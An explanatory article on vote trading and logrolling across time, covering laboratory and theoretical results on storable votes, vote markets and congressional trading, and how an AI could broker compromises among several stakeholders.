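# Trading influence over time: logrolling, storable votes and AI-mediated compromise among stakeholders

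## What does it mean to trade influence now for influence later?

When several people, groups or institutions share control over a series of decisions, one of them can give way on a decision it cares little about in return for getting its way on another. Legislators call this logrolling, or vote trading. The trade is intertemporal if one side gets its influence now and the other gets it later. Political scientists and economists have written about such bargains for more than a century, mostly those made in parliaments and committees. People can make the same bargains when they use an AI system to help them reach agreement, or share one that acts for them all. The stakeholders are those with a recognised say in the decisions, and a stakeholder's influence is how much its wishes change a decision.

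### Two parties and two decisions

Suppose two stakeholders, A and B, share an AI system that must decide one matter today and another next year, and they disagree on both. Winning today's decision is worth 9 to A and 3 to B. Winning next year's is worth 2 to A and 8 to B, and losing is worth nothing to either. These numbers measure intensity, which is how much a stakeholder cares about winning a decision, regardless of which side it favours.

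If a coin flip settles each decision, A and B each expect 5.5. They could instead agree that A makes today's decision and B makes next year's.

| | Value of today's decision | Value of next year's decision | Expected from two coin tosses | From the trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 5.5 | 8 |

Both do better with the trade, so the coin tosses were not Pareto optimal. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. The trade is Pareto optimal because A could get more only by reducing B's chance of winning next year.

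So far a win next year has counted for as much as a win today. A discount factor, d, adjusts for the delay. It is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of a benefit one period from now as a fraction of its value today. The coin tosses are now worth 1.5 + 4d to B and the trade is worth 8d, so B accepts only if d is above 0.375. At d = 0.9, the trade is worth 7.2 to B and the coin tosses 5.1. At d = 0.3, the trade is worth 2.4 and the coin tosses 2.7, so B does better to refuse. A gains from the trade at any d, because 9 today is more than 4.5 + d. These calculations also assume that A keeps its word next year.

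A and B can still make a deal after B refuses the swap. A gains so much from the swap that it can give B a chance of winning today's decision, for instance through a draw that A wins 85% of the time. If d is 0.3 for both, B then expects 2.85, slightly more than from the coin tosses, and A expects 7.65, compared with 4.8 from the tosses.

### Intensity and patience

The gain in this case comes from differences in how strongly each side cares about each issue. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on training AI negotiators, has an even simpler example in which two agents divide three books, a hat and two balls. The first agent values each book and each ball at 2 and the hat at 0. The second values the hat at 6, each ball at 2 and the books at 0. If the first takes the books and the second takes the hat, neither gives up anything it wants, and they only have to negotiate over the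 balls. They divide all the items at once, so neither agent has to wait for its share.

If one stakeholder is more patient than the other, both can gain from trading influence over time even when they care equally about every decision. Suppose A and B each value winning any decision at 10 and would otherwise settle each one by coin toss. Giving up today's decision for next year's can never benefit B, because 10d exceeds 5 + 5d only if B's discount factor, d, is greater than 1. B therefore needs more than one later decision in exchange. Let A's discount factor be 0.3 and B's 0.9, and add a third decision in two years. If A takes the first decision and B the other two, A gets 10 instead of the 6.95 expected from coin tosses, and B gets 17.1 instead of 13.55. *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* (Lehrer and Pauzner, 1999) shows that two players who discount the future differently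 can typically reach payoffs that no mixture of single-round outcomes would give them, but that many of these plans would not hold up among self-interested players.

People do find such trades, at least in a laboratory. *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences* (Agranov, Kim and Yariv, 2023) reports an experiment in which 204 participants played a repeated game in pairs. In each round, the two could coordinate on giving 6 points to either player and 1 to the other, and if they failed to coordinate, both got nothing. The experimenters simulated patience by giving each player a fixed chance of staying in the game after every round. In one version, the impatient player's chance was 30% and the patient player's was 90%. By the third round, the impatient player has only a 9% chance of still earning anything, while the patient player has an 81% chance. The efficient plan is therefore for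 the impatient player to take the 6 points in the first two rounds and the patient player to take them in every later round. This gives them expected totals of about 7.9 and 50.5 points respectively, compared with 6.9 and 33.7 if they take turns, starting with the impatient player.

In 93% of these games the pairs made a trade of this kind, with the impatient player usually going first for two or three rounds. When both players had a 90% chance of continuing, 91% of pairs simply took turns. The participants knew each other's patience exactly and could talk the plan over before they started, advantages that real stakeholders may lack.

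Patience can also differ with career stage. *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games* (Kim and Morooka, 2023) studies organisations whose members retire and are replaced. Members can trade across time even though they all share one discount factor, because a member about to leave gives no weight to what happens afterwards and a newcomer does. The room for trade shrinks as the shared discount factor approaches 1, because one member's loss then roughly equals another's gain.

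Decisions also tend to be indivisible, which makes exact repayment difficult. *Valuating payoff streams under unequal discount factors* (Salonen and Vartiainen, 2008) considers a patient and an impatient player who share one indivisible prize per period and cannot use lotteries. It finds that even tiny changes in the patient player's payoff can make the impatient player's best available payoff jump. A lottery like the 85% draw above removes much of the difficulty, if the parties accept that repayment will depend partly on chance.

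### Comparing one person's gain with another's

A and B could strike their bargain without a common scale. A compared 9 with 5.5 and B compared 8 with 5.5, each on their own scale, so both would still accept if all of B's numbers were multiplied by a hundred. Miller's encyclopedia entry *Logrolling* (1999) makes the same observation about political trades in general. Each person's numbers still need a meaning, which economists usually define through choices under risk. Leaving discounting aside, A's values of 9 and 2 for the two decisions mean that A would be as content with a certain win next year as with a two-in-nine chance of winning today.

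Saying that the trade raised the total from 11 to 17, or that A gained more from it than B, requires measuring both parties' gains on a common scale. People have long disputed whether such statements mean anything. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that they have no scientific standing, because nobody can look into another person's mind and measure their satisfaction.

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, thought this objection much exaggerated. Someone with a spare concert ticket can usually tell which friend would enjoy it most. Harsanyi separated two comparisons that people often confuse: who is better off (levels) and who would gain more from a change (differences). Adding up utilities requires comparing differences. He argued that the same psychological laws govern everybody and that people's tastes differ because of their genes, education and experience,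 so an observer who knows something of those causes can estimate how much another person would gain. The estimate may be badly wrong, especially across cultures, but Harsanyi thought it would still be meaningful. He allowed that the method might fail in some cases, such as judging the pleasure that devotees claim to take in a very esoteric kind of abstract art.

The argument relies on a psychology that humans share, so it helps much less when a stakeholder is a ministry or a company. The parties may then have to negotiate a scale.

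### Majority voting and the case for logrolling

Under majority voting, a vote counts the same however strongly the voter feels, so three members who mildly favour a proposal will defeat two who strongly oppose it.

The two can respond by logrolling. The word comes from the American frontier, where, as Miller recounts, neighbours helped one another move logs too heavy for a single family. By 1809 commentators were using it to condemn political deals. In *The Process of Government* (1908), Arthur Bentley conceded that it was a term of abuse but held that the practice was simply how legislatures work: "It is trading. It is the adjustment of interests."

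The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock turned this observation into a theory in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in the chapter that appears online as Econlib's *Simple Majority Voting*. They objected that majority voting ignores how strongly people feel. A person passionately opposed to a measure and a person slightly in favour of it have equal weight, although both would be better off if the first could offer the second something in exchange for their vote. They imagined a national referendum to bar Southern Democrats from free radio time, which might well pass on lukewarm support. Congress would never adopt the measure, because the threatened minority's representatives would promise their votes on other bills to anyone who helped defeat it. Buchanan and Tullock noted that logrolling changes a result only where the minority feels more strongly than the majority.

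Buchanan and Tullock's best-known illustration is a township of a hundred farmers, in which four or five families depend on each local road and everybody pays for repairs through a property tax. If the farmers vote on one road at a time, every repair is voted down, because nearly all of them would be paying for a road they never use. If they can trade votes, the roads get repaired. But Buchanan and Tullock also saw that a bargain needs only 51 farmers, and the other 49 still have to pay their share. This cost is an externality, a gain or loss that a trade causes to someone outside it. Harm to outsiders is the main reason later theorists have been less confident that logrolling is beneficial.

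A vote is also worth trading for only if it is pivotal, meaning that the outcome would change if its holder voted the other way. When a committee of five splits three to two, each of the three winning votes is pivotal and neither of the losing votes is. *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?* (Casella and Macé, 2020), a survey of the theory, credits William Riker and Steven Brams with observing in 1973 that a trade between two voters can benefit both only if each gives up a pivotal vote. Caring more about an issue than another voter does is therefore not enough to make a trade worthwhile.

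### Four ways to move influence between decisions

A and B could reach their bargain by four routes, which ask for very different amounts of trust.

A and B could swap named votes, with B voting A's way today and A promising to vote B's way next year. B delivers first, so B carries all the risk that the promise is broken. Miller compares them to two growers who want to exchange apples for oranges when the apples ripen first. The orange grower has to make a credible promise, perhaps through an enforceable contract. Buchanan and Tullock pointed out that a secret ballot adds to the risk, because nobody can tell whether a voter kept a commitment. They expected open trading mainly in small bodies that vote publicly on one measure after another.

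Bundling puts both matters into one package, which the group accepts or rejects as a whole. If A and B adopt a single instruction to the AI today that settles both questions, neither has a vote left to withhold. Trust matters again if somebody can reopen the second half before it takes effect. Bundling also requires the parties to know now what next year's question will be. Political parties similarly bundle policies into programmes, and a voter who cares enough about one item will back a party despite disliking its other policies. Buchanan and Tullock called this implicit logrolling.

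Stakeholders can also save their own votes, under a rule known as storable votes. Suppose A and B each have two votes to spread over the two decisions. If A spends both today and B keeps both for next year, each wins the decision it cares about more. Casella and Macé describe this as trading votes with oneself only. B has to trust that the rule will still be in force next year, but it needs no promise from A.

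The last route does away with votes. A joint decision-maker, here an AI, multiplies each party's expected utility by a weight and chooses the option with the largest sum. If the weights are equal and A's and B's utilities are on a common scale, the AI sides with A today (4.5 against 1.5) and with B next year (4 against 1). If the parties cannot agree on a scale, they can give A more weight today and B more next year. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that shifting weights can also be useful when the parties hold different beliefs about what will happen. Under this arrangement, A and B need not rely on each other's promises, but they do have to rely on the AI, on whoever can change its weights, and on honest reports of how much each decision matters to them. B could win both decisions by claiming that today's was worth 10 to it.

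### What an AI could do

*A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (2025) describes a mediator in law as a neutral third party who helps people in a dispute reach a voluntary agreement without imposing a decision. An AI can fit that definition as an adviser, a broker or a record-keeper, but not if it also makes the decision. People often use the word "mediator" for all four roles.

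An adviser helps stakeholders think. It might ask A which of the two decisions matters more, or recommend that A give up next year's. Professional mediators similarly distinguish facilitative mediation, which means asking questions and leaving the parties to find their own solution, from evaluative mediation, which means offering opinions on the issues. *ProMediate* (2025), a framework for testing AI mediators, incorporates this distinction.

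A broker goes further by proposing a specific trade to everyone. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) models an AI mediator that proposes a compromise, and the members vote on whether to accept it. Brokers can help when neither side wants to be the first to admit what it would give up. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI mediators suggested trade-offs more often than human mediators did.

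The record-keeper would only note that B gave way today and that A owes B next year's decision, then report whether A gives way in turn. This would supply the evidence that a secret ballot conceals, but the record-keeper could not force A to honor the agreement.

A decision-maker that acts for one party is easy to confuse with one that acts for all of them. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave 243 people different kinds of AI help in a three-person bargaining game. One kind, the Advisor, recommended moves that the player could reject, and another, the Delegate, made the player's moves itself. Players preferred the Advisor to the Delegate by 44% to 19%, but the group's total gains rose significantly only when players had access to the Delegate. Each Delegate still bargained for one player against the other two. The agent that Critch and Russell analyse instead serves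 all its principals under one policy, so they have nothing left to bargain over once they agree on it.

One system may well hold several of these roles at once. *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), a design study, recommends that a team always be able to tell whether an AI is summarising, translating, advising or challenging, because the team has to trust it differently in each role. The system that A and B share could suggest the swap, record it and carry it out a year later. B would then rely less on A's good faith than on nobody changing the system's instructions in the meantime.

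## Does swapping votes leave the group better off?

Only A and B had a stake in the two decisions they traded votes on. If a third stakeholder also cares about the results, a swap can hurt that stakeholder more than it helps A and B. Economists and political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how often this happens. Casella and Macé conclude that trading votes, whether for other votes or for money, is typically inefficient, though they find exceptions.

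### The standard model

Theorists usually model a committee of N voters, with N odd to rule out ties, voting on K proposals, each decided by simple majority. Each voter assigns a value to each proposal passing, positive if the voter is in favour and negative if opposed. The absolute value is the voter's intensity. A voter's payoff is the sum of its values for the proposals that pass, and failed proposals contribute zero.

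Adding up values in this way assumes separable preferences, meaning that a voter's view of one proposal does not depend on whether another passes. A stakeholder who wants new servers only if the group also hires someone to run them does not fit the model.

Riker and Brams treated votes as physical ballots, each marked with a proposal. Each voter starts with one ballot for every proposal and can trade ballots before the vote, so after a swap one voter might hold two ballots on X and none on Y. Voters cannot take back a ballot they have traded, so the model leaves out broken promises, and any harm found in it would remain even if every stakeholder kept its word.

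This is also why both votes in a worthwhile swap must be pivotal, as Riker and Brams observed. When a ballot changes hands, the result on that proposal can change only if the two traders disagree about it, and the change goes against the trader who gave the ballot up. A swap that changes only one result therefore hurts one of the traders, so both can gain only if at least two results change, one in each trader's favour.

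### Three swaps that leave everyone worse off

In *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973), Riker and Brams imagined three voters and six proposals, with the following values.

| | X | Y | W | Z | T | V | Payoff if all pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Voter 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

If nobody trades, every proposal passes by two votes to one and each voter gets 2. But voter 2 would rather stop Y than pass X, and voter 3 would rather stop X than pass Y. Voter 2 gives voter 3 its vote on X in exchange for voter 3's vote on Y, so both proposals fail. Each trader gives up a gain of 2 to avoid a loss of 4.

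Voter 1 wanted both proposals and is now at −4. It then gives voter 2 its W ballot in exchange for the Z ballot, and W and Z fail as well. Finally, voter 3 gives voter 1 its T ballot in exchange for the V ballot. No proposal passes, and all three voters end with 0.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| After voters 2 and 3 swap X and Y | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| After voters 1 and 2 swap W and Z | −2 | 6 | −2 |
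| After voters 1 and 3 swap T and V | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cause is an externality. In every swap, each trader gains 2 and the voter left out loses 6, because that voter wanted both of the proposals that fail. Each voter takes part in two swaps and sits out one, and so gains 4 and loses 6.

Refusing to trade would not have protected voter 1. After swapping votes on X and Y, voters 2 and 3 could also swap votes on V and W, so that only Z and T passed. Voters 2 and 3 would then have 5 each, and voter 1 would have −8. An AI broker that proposed a swap as soon as it found two stakeholders who would accept it could recommend every step of either sequence. To avoid this, it would have to count the losses to stakeholders outside each swap.

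### Where the trading stops

Each swap changes which votes are pivotal, which may make another swap worthwhile. Riker and Brams suspected that trading could cycle endlessly unless somebody restricted it. Casella and Palfrey (2019), in *Trading Votes for Votes. A Dynamic Theory*, proved that from any starting allocation of votes, some finite sequence of trades leads to a stable one, where no group of voters can make a further trade that benefits all its members. If every beneficial trade has some chance of happening, the voters will eventually reach a stable allocation.

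The reasoning is simplest for swaps between pairs. Casella and Palfrey give each voter a score by multiplying the votes they hold on each proposal by their intensity on it and adding up the results. In Riker and Brams's example, every voter starts with a score of 18. Each swap gives both traders a ballot worth 4 to them in return for one worth 2, so after two swaps each, all three voters have a score of 22. Because the supply of ballots is fixed, scores cannot rise for ever, and the swapping has to end. Higher scores don't necessarily mean higher welfare, since payoffs in the example fell from 2 to 0 over the same swaps.

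If coalitions of any size can trade, a stable allocation must produce a Pareto optimal outcome. Otherwise, all the voters could make a trade together that left everyone better off. For example, three voters who were all at 0 would make such a trade by returning the ballots they had traded.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. The allocation that leaves voter 1 with −8 and the others with 5 each is also stable and Pareto optimal, because voters 2 and 3 cannot both do better. If the payoffs are on a common scale, they total 2, down from 6 before any trading.

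Large coalitions can also undo their own trades. Casella and Palfrey describe seven voters and four proposals, all of which pass by four votes to three. Voters 1 to 4 each gain 2 from one proposal and lose 1 from each of the others, so each has a payoff of −1. By exchanging ballots, these four can defeat all the proposals and get 0 each. Voters 1 and 2 then trade back their ballots to revive the two proposals they favour, which gives them 1 each and leaves voters 3 and 4 with −2 each. Voters 3 and 4 then revive theirs, and everyone is back where they began. This can happen even though every exchange is binding, because nothing prevents further exchanges. A mediator could close trading once the group had agreed on a package, though Casella and Palfrey leave open whether limits on retrading would make a stable result easier or harder to reach.

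Tullock hoped that logrolling would bring out the genuine will of the majority. One test is whether trading leads to the Condorcet winner, the combined outcome that a majority prefers to every other combination. A Condorcet winner does not always exist, but when it does, it is the outcome the group would reach without trading. If the minority got its way on any proposal, a majority would prefer the same combination with that one result reversed, so the combination could not be the Condorcet winner. Trading can therefore keep the group at the Condorcet winner, or return the group to it after earlier trades, but it cannot lead to a Condorcet winner that voting without trades would have missed.

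With three voters or two proposals, trading always ends at the Condorcet winner, the outcome that a majority prefers to each alternative, if there is one. In larger cases it can end elsewhere. One of Casella and Palfrey's examples has five voters and three proposals, P, Q and R. Without trade all three pass, and this is the Condorcet winner. Voter 2 values the proposals at −7, 1 and 4, a total of −2. It swaps votes with voter 3 to defeat P and Q, which raises its payoff to 4. Voters 4 and 5 then swap to restore both, and voters 1 and 3 swap to defeat Q and R. Trading stops with only P in force, which leaves voter 2 with −7, compared with −2 if nobody had traded.

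### Would foresight help?

Voter 2 went wrong by treating its swap as the last one. Casella and Macé report that, at least under one definition of foresight, working out how others will respond makes matters worse. Having voters, or AI agents advising them, look ahead may therefore not solve the problem.

Under that definition, a voter joins a trade only if they prefer the final result, after all later trades, to the result if trading stopped before their own move. In some committees, no sequence of such trades ends at a stable allocation. This can happen when a swap would improve on the starting position but other voters would then reverse it, restoring the original results. Far-sighted voters have no reason to make that swap, but the starting position is still not stable because the swap would improve on it.

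Far-sighted trading cannot lead to the Condorcet winner either, because these voters trade only to reach a result they prefer to the present one, and the present one is already the Condorcet winner. Casella and Macé caution that other definitions of foresight might give better results. But having an AI plan many moves ahead for each stakeholder would not by itself remove the externality, since each plan would still serve only those taking part in it.

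### What people do when they can swap

Casella and Palfrey (2021), in *Trading Votes for Votes*, tested the theory in the laboratory. In an earlier working paper on the experiment, they reported results from 85 university students in committees of five (Casella and Palfrey, 2017). Committees voted on two proposals in one version of the experiment and three in the other two versions. Participants could see everyone's values and votes on their screens. They posted offers to swap a vote on one proposal for a vote on another, and before confirming a swap they saw how it would affect the results. Trading stayed open for two or three minutes, with ten more seconds after every swap.

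When trading closed, the allocation was stable in 76% of cases with two proposals and 64% in each version with three. Casella and Macé report an overall figure of more than two thirds for the published study. Stability is a fairly weak test, because even a random swap can widen a majority until no single vote is pivotal. The students still ended closer to stability than simulated random traders. In all 29 cases, they also gained votes on average where the theory predicted they would buy and lost votes where it predicted they would sell.

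Only 17% to 26% of individual swaps immediately benefited both traders, compared with 1% to 3% of random swaps. More than 40% changed neither trader's payoff. Participants often collected votes on the proposals they cared about most, even when the extra votes could not change the result. Casella and Palfrey suggest that participants were guarding against later trades by others. Participants showed little of the more elaborate foresight in the theory. Fewer than 10% of swaps left both traders better off at the end of the round than when they made the swap.

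This cautious hoarding of votes widened the majorities, which left fewer pivotal votes to trade and kept many results as they would have been without trading. The no-trade outcome was the most common in all three versions, and in the committees that Casella and Palfrey designed, it also gave the highest total payoff. An AI broker that helped people find pivotal swaps quickly might remove the protection that this caution gave the group.

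### How often does a swap help the whole group?

Participants in the experiment knew one another's values, but real stakeholders often don't, and they may lie about their own to seem like better trading partners. Jones (2024), in *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems*, models voters who know how preferences are distributed across the group but not what their partner prefers. Two of them can trade votes on two proposals, and Jones asks whether the swap raises the group's expected total payoff.

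In the simplest case, eleven voters have values spread evenly between −1 and 1, and each trader offers its vote on the proposal it cares less about. Suppose a trader gains a vote on a proposal it cares about with intensity u, and this overturns a six-to-five decision in its favour. The change pleases five voters and disappoints six. Four bystanders on each side cancel out on average, so the trader's gain of u has to outweigh two losses. Its partner's loss averages 1/3, because this is the proposal the partner cares less about, and the remaining bystander's loss averages 1/2. The net effect is u − 5/6 on average.

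On the other proposal, the partner gains 2/3 on average, the trader loses w and an extra bystander again loses 1/2, for a net effect of 1/6 − w. The two reversals are equally likely, so the swap helps the group on average only if

(u − 5/6) + (1/6 − w) > 0, or u − w > 2/3.

The trader gains on average whenever u is larger than w, but the group gains only if u exceeds w by more than two thirds of the intensity scale. One swap in nine meets that condition, though the proportion depends heavily on how preferences are distributed.

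| Voters' values | Share of swaps that help the group on average |
|---|---|
| Strong on both sides | 0% |
| Spread evenly | 11% |
| Mostly close to indifference | 24.5% |
| Estimated from a 2020 survey of Americans on inequality and regulation | 38.5% |
| Passionate opponents, lukewarm supporters | about 95% |

The last row resembles Buchanan and Tullock's radio referendum. Logrolling works very well in that case, but Jones finds that its benefits shrink when everybody can trade, because each swap is then less likely to decide an outcome. The survey figure comes from hypothetical committees assigned real people's opinions, so it does not measure what legislators would do.

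Jones sees some hope because the swaps most valuable to the traders are also the most likely to help the group. A mediator could therefore reject swaps in which the traders had little to gain. But such a threshold would reward stakeholders for exaggerating how strongly they feel, and it would require a common scale of intensity, which they may lack.

### Selling votes

A swap needs two voters who each want what the other has. Selling votes for money, or for tokens that people value, avoids this requirement but creates another difficulty. *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012) illustrates it with three people. Ann and Alex support a plan worth 12 to Ann and 10 to Alex, but Bob would lose 30. The plan passes two to one, although Bob loses more than Ann and Alex gain together.

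Bob could pay Ann and Alex 13 each for their votes, and all three would be better off than under the plan. In an ordinary market, though, he would never buy both, since one vote gives him a majority. At a price below 10, nobody sells. Between 10 and 12, Alex is willing to sell, but once Bob has that vote, Ann's no longer affects the outcome, so she would sell at any price and there are more votes for sale than Bob wants. Between 12 and 30, both offer to sell, but Bob wants only one. Above 30, he buys none. No price balances supply and demand, so there is no ordinary competitive equilibrium.

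Casella and colleagues avoid this problem by letting voters randomise between buying and selling. Supply then has to match demand only on average, and a rationing rule deals with any surplus or shortage. In their equilibrium, almost everybody offers to sell. The person with the strongest preference tries to buy enough votes for a majority, and the person with the second strongest randomises between doing the same and selling. Anything short of a majority is useless to a buyer, so whenever votes are traded, one person controls the decision. Quadratic voting is one attempt to prevent this, by making each additional vote cost more than the last.

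Control tends to go to someone who cares a great deal, but everyone else's interests then stop counting. In a large enough group, simple majority voting does better on average. Casella and Macé describe a similar problem when a known minority faces a known majority. The minority wins more often than the strength of its preferences justifies, and in very large groups it wins about half the time, no matter how small it is.

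Laboratory evidence supports these predictions. In one experiment that Casella and Macé review, minorities of two faced majorities of three. Open trading gave the minority too many victories and left participants worse off overall than majority voting would have. When the groups' leaders bargained with each other instead, the minority won too rarely, but participants were better off overall than under majority voting. Organisation therefore seems to matter, perhaps because the majority's leader has to consider the whole side before selling votes.

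A central coordinator can rule out harmful vote sales, but it also blocks some useful ones. Philipson and Snyder (1996) imagined a floor manager who sets the price and goes ahead only if every member of the majority agrees to sell. Suppose that two opponents of a measure would lose 4 each, while its three supporters would gain 1, 1 and 5. Stopping the measure would be efficient, because the opponents have 8 at stake and the supporters 7. But the manager pays all the supporters equally, so persuading the one who would gain 5 means paying 15 in total, which is more than the opponents stand to lose. An AI broker could offer 1, 1 and 5 if it knew the supporters' true values, but once they realised this, each would have a reason to ask for 5.

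### Paying for a result instead of a vote

Bob could avoid the trouble with redundant votes by letting Ann and Alex keep their votes and promising them money if the group drops the plan. Lazrak and Zhang (2025), in *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency*, study such promises in a committee that votes on a reform whose total benefits exceed its total costs. Before the vote, members can promise one another payments that depend on the result.

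Dropping the plan is worth 30 to Bob, but Ann would lose 12 and Alex 10. If Bob promised Alex 10, Ann could offer Alex up to 12 to keep supporting the plan. To be safe from counter-offers, Bob has to cover their combined loss of 22, which still leaves him 8 ahead. Competition for votes therefore makes him cover the harm to both opponents, whereas in the vote market he could buy one vote and ignore the harm to whoever did not sell.

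Lazrak and Zhang prove that there are sets of promises that no coalition can profitably upset, and that the efficient reform passes under all of them. The theory does not fully determine how the payments are divided. It also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's values, that promises are enforceable and that nobody withdraws a promise without the recipient's consent. If members could withdraw promises freely, there might be no equilibrium.

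Lazrak and Zhang suggest that the payments could stand for favours, including logrolling. But in their model, the giver loses exactly what the recipient gains, and nobody else is affected. If Bob instead promised Alex his vote on next year's decision, this could harm Ann, much as the swap between voters 2 and 3 harmed voter 1. The efficiency result therefore fits money or a share of a budget better than it fits influence over a later decision that affects the whole group.

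### When votes divide a budget

Most of the problems so far arise in winner-take-all decisions, where a vote has no effect unless it is pivotal, in which case it decides the whole outcome. *Strategic Vote Trading in Power Sharing Systems* (Xefteris and Ziros, 2017) studies elections in which a voter's payoff rises in proportion to their side's share of the vote, so every vote has an effect however the others are cast.

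Suppose that Ann, Alex and Bob are dividing a fund, and that each vote decides whether a third of it goes to a plan. Without trading, Ann and Alex vote for the plan and it gets two thirds of the money. Ann gains 8, Alex gains about 6.7 and Bob loses 20. Each vote Bob buys saves him 10, while selling a vote loses Ann 4 and Alex about 3.3, before payment. At any price between 4 and 10, Bob wants both votes and both are for sale, so he buys them, the plan gets nothing and the group as a whole is better off.

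Proportional division solves the problem of the missing price, but one person's sale can still harm another. At a price of 9, Ann and Alex receive 9 each and Bob's total cost falls to 18, so all three gain. At a price of 5, Ann and Alex still sell, because each would lose more by being the only one to hold out, and they end up with 5 each, less than they had before trading.

Xefteris and Ziros obtain a stronger result by assuming that voters know only their own preferences and have no reason to expect others to favour one side more than the other. Other people's trades are then as likely to help a voter as to hurt them, and the effects cancel out on average. Since anyone can decline to trade, every voter expects to do at least as well as they would without a market. In later work that Casella and Macé discuss, Xefteris and Ziros found that the result fails when everyone's preferences are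 known. In that case, only the voter who cares most on each side buys votes, and the group may do worse than it would without trading.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Vote Trading in Power-Sharing Systems*, Tsakas, Xefteris and Ziros (2021) found that, as theory predicted, selling votes raised welfare when outcomes were proportional and could lower it under majority rule. But the gains were less universal than predicted, and Casella and Macé note that some participants lost out in the long run. These studies concern votes sold for money. Jones points to a study by Samsonov, Solé-Ollé and Xefteris (2023) that extends the analysis to swapping votes for votes, in a system where the number of votes determines how far a reform goes.

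An AI that distributes computing time, staff hours or grant money can often divide them this way. If 1,000 hours of computing time are split equally across ten votes, each vote is worth 100 hours. A stakeholder can then judge an offer without predicting how everybody else will vote, and nobody can take all 1,000 hours by buying one decisive vote. But this works only if half the hours are worth about half as much. If a project needs 800 hours to produce anything, giving it 500 wastes them. For decisions that cannot be divided, a draw like the one A could offer B keeps expected payoffs proportional, as long as each side's chance of winning is proportional to its votes.

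The AI would also have to be careful about what it revealed, because the guarantee that Xefteris and Ziros found depends on voters not knowing which side the others are on. A broker learns what each stakeholder wants in order to find trades, and publishing this might help them negotiate. Keeping it private until trading has closed would stay closer to the conditions of the result, though stakeholders who have worked together for years may already know one another's positions.

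## How much do legislators trade votes, and to what effect?

Jones calls it nearly impossible to gather data on real vote trading. In laboratory experiments, researchers know what each vote is worth to participants because they assign the values. They lack this information about legislators, who also rarely record their deals. Both sides have a reason to keep a trade quiet, because their voters and allies may resent seeing them help pass a bill they were expected to oppose. On the official record, a traded vote looks the same as one cast out of conviction.

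Researchers therefore estimate how each legislator would have voted without a deal, then look for votes that depart from that estimate. Their evidence of trading is only as reliable as the estimate. Even firm proof of trading would not show whether it passes bills that would otherwise have failed, or whether it leaves the public better off. Of these questions, researchers know the most about whether trading occurs and the least about whether the public benefits.

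### Surprising votes on farms and cities

Suppose a representative from a city votes for farm subsidies, and one from farm country votes for urban housing. Local interests explain neither vote. The two may have traded votes, or they may both favour government spending. A researcher who cannot fully measure their ideology could mistake that shared preference for a trade.

Stratmann (1992), in *The Effects of Logrolling on Congressional Voting*, tried to tell these explanations apart. He modelled how the unobserved influences on different votes were correlated, allowing for both trading and ideology that the usual measures miss. He found trading coalitions on some votes but not on others.

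In a second study, *Logrolling in the U.S. Congress*, Stratmann (1995) examined votes on which observers had already reported trading among supporters of urban, labour and farm subsidies. He concluded that agreements to trade votes were widespread, that they had led many Democratic members of Congress to change their votes, and that the party had helped its members make them. He chose these votes because people already suspected trading, so "widespread" applies only to them. His method depends on such prior knowledge, so it cannot easily show how common trading is across everything a legislature does.

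### Looking for returned favours

Computers later let researchers search more broadly, across decades of votes. *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* (Guerrero and Matter, 2016) analysed more than 9 million individual votes from 40 years of the US Congress to find pairs of legislators who had each voted unexpectedly for a bill the other had sponsored.

They began with lopsided votes, where one more supporter is worth little and legislators have less reason to trade. They used these votes to estimate each legislator's position on a single political scale, and then the probability that the legislator would vote yes on any given bill. Then, in votes decided by a margin of five or fewer, they identified legislators who had voted yes although the model predicted a no. For example, this might include a senator who voted for a bill despite having only a 10% predicted chance of supporting it.

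Guerrero and Matter linked each of these legislators to everyone who had sponsored or co-sponsored the bill, and checked whether any of those sponsors had done the same in return. One surprising vote can create dozens of links if a bill has dozens of co-sponsors, so counting every reciprocal link would exaggerate the amount of trading. They instead calculated

t = 2R / W,

where R is the number of legislators with at least one returned favour and W is the total number of links.

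Some favours will appear to be returned by pure chance. To find out how many, Guerrero and Matter generated 10,000 artificial networks in which legislators departed from their expected votes at random, with the probabilities that the model gave. If t₀ is the average result from these networks, their logrolling index is

ℓ = (t − t₀) / (1 − t₀).

An index of 0 means no more reciprocity than chance would produce. For example, if t were 10% and chance alone gave 8%, the index would be about 0.022. Guerrero and Matter then kept only the pairs in which, according to the model, the exchange would have benefited both legislators.

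| | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Average logrolling index, where significantly above zero | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| Legislators with at least one apparent trade | 37% | 31% |
| Bills with at least one apparent trade | 6% | 2% |
| Apparently traded votes | 810 | 4,114 |
| Share of all votes cast | 0.07% | 0.05% |
| Share of these trades that crossed party lines | 63% | 42% |

About a third of legislators seem to have traded votes at some point, but the trades account for fewer than one vote in a thousand. Trading both within and across parties fell sharply in the most recent years of the data, as the parties grew further apart. Guerrero and Matter suggest that trading can help overcome polarisation only up to a point.

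The gaps between votes are weak evidence that some legislators wait a long time for repayment. The votes that two senators could have exchanged were 4.8 years apart on average, and those of two House members, who face re-election every two years, were 4.2 years apart. But nobody knows which vote repaid which. Guerrero and Matter averaged over every possible pairing, so two legislators who repaid each other within weeks, and did so again a decade later, would appear to have waited years.

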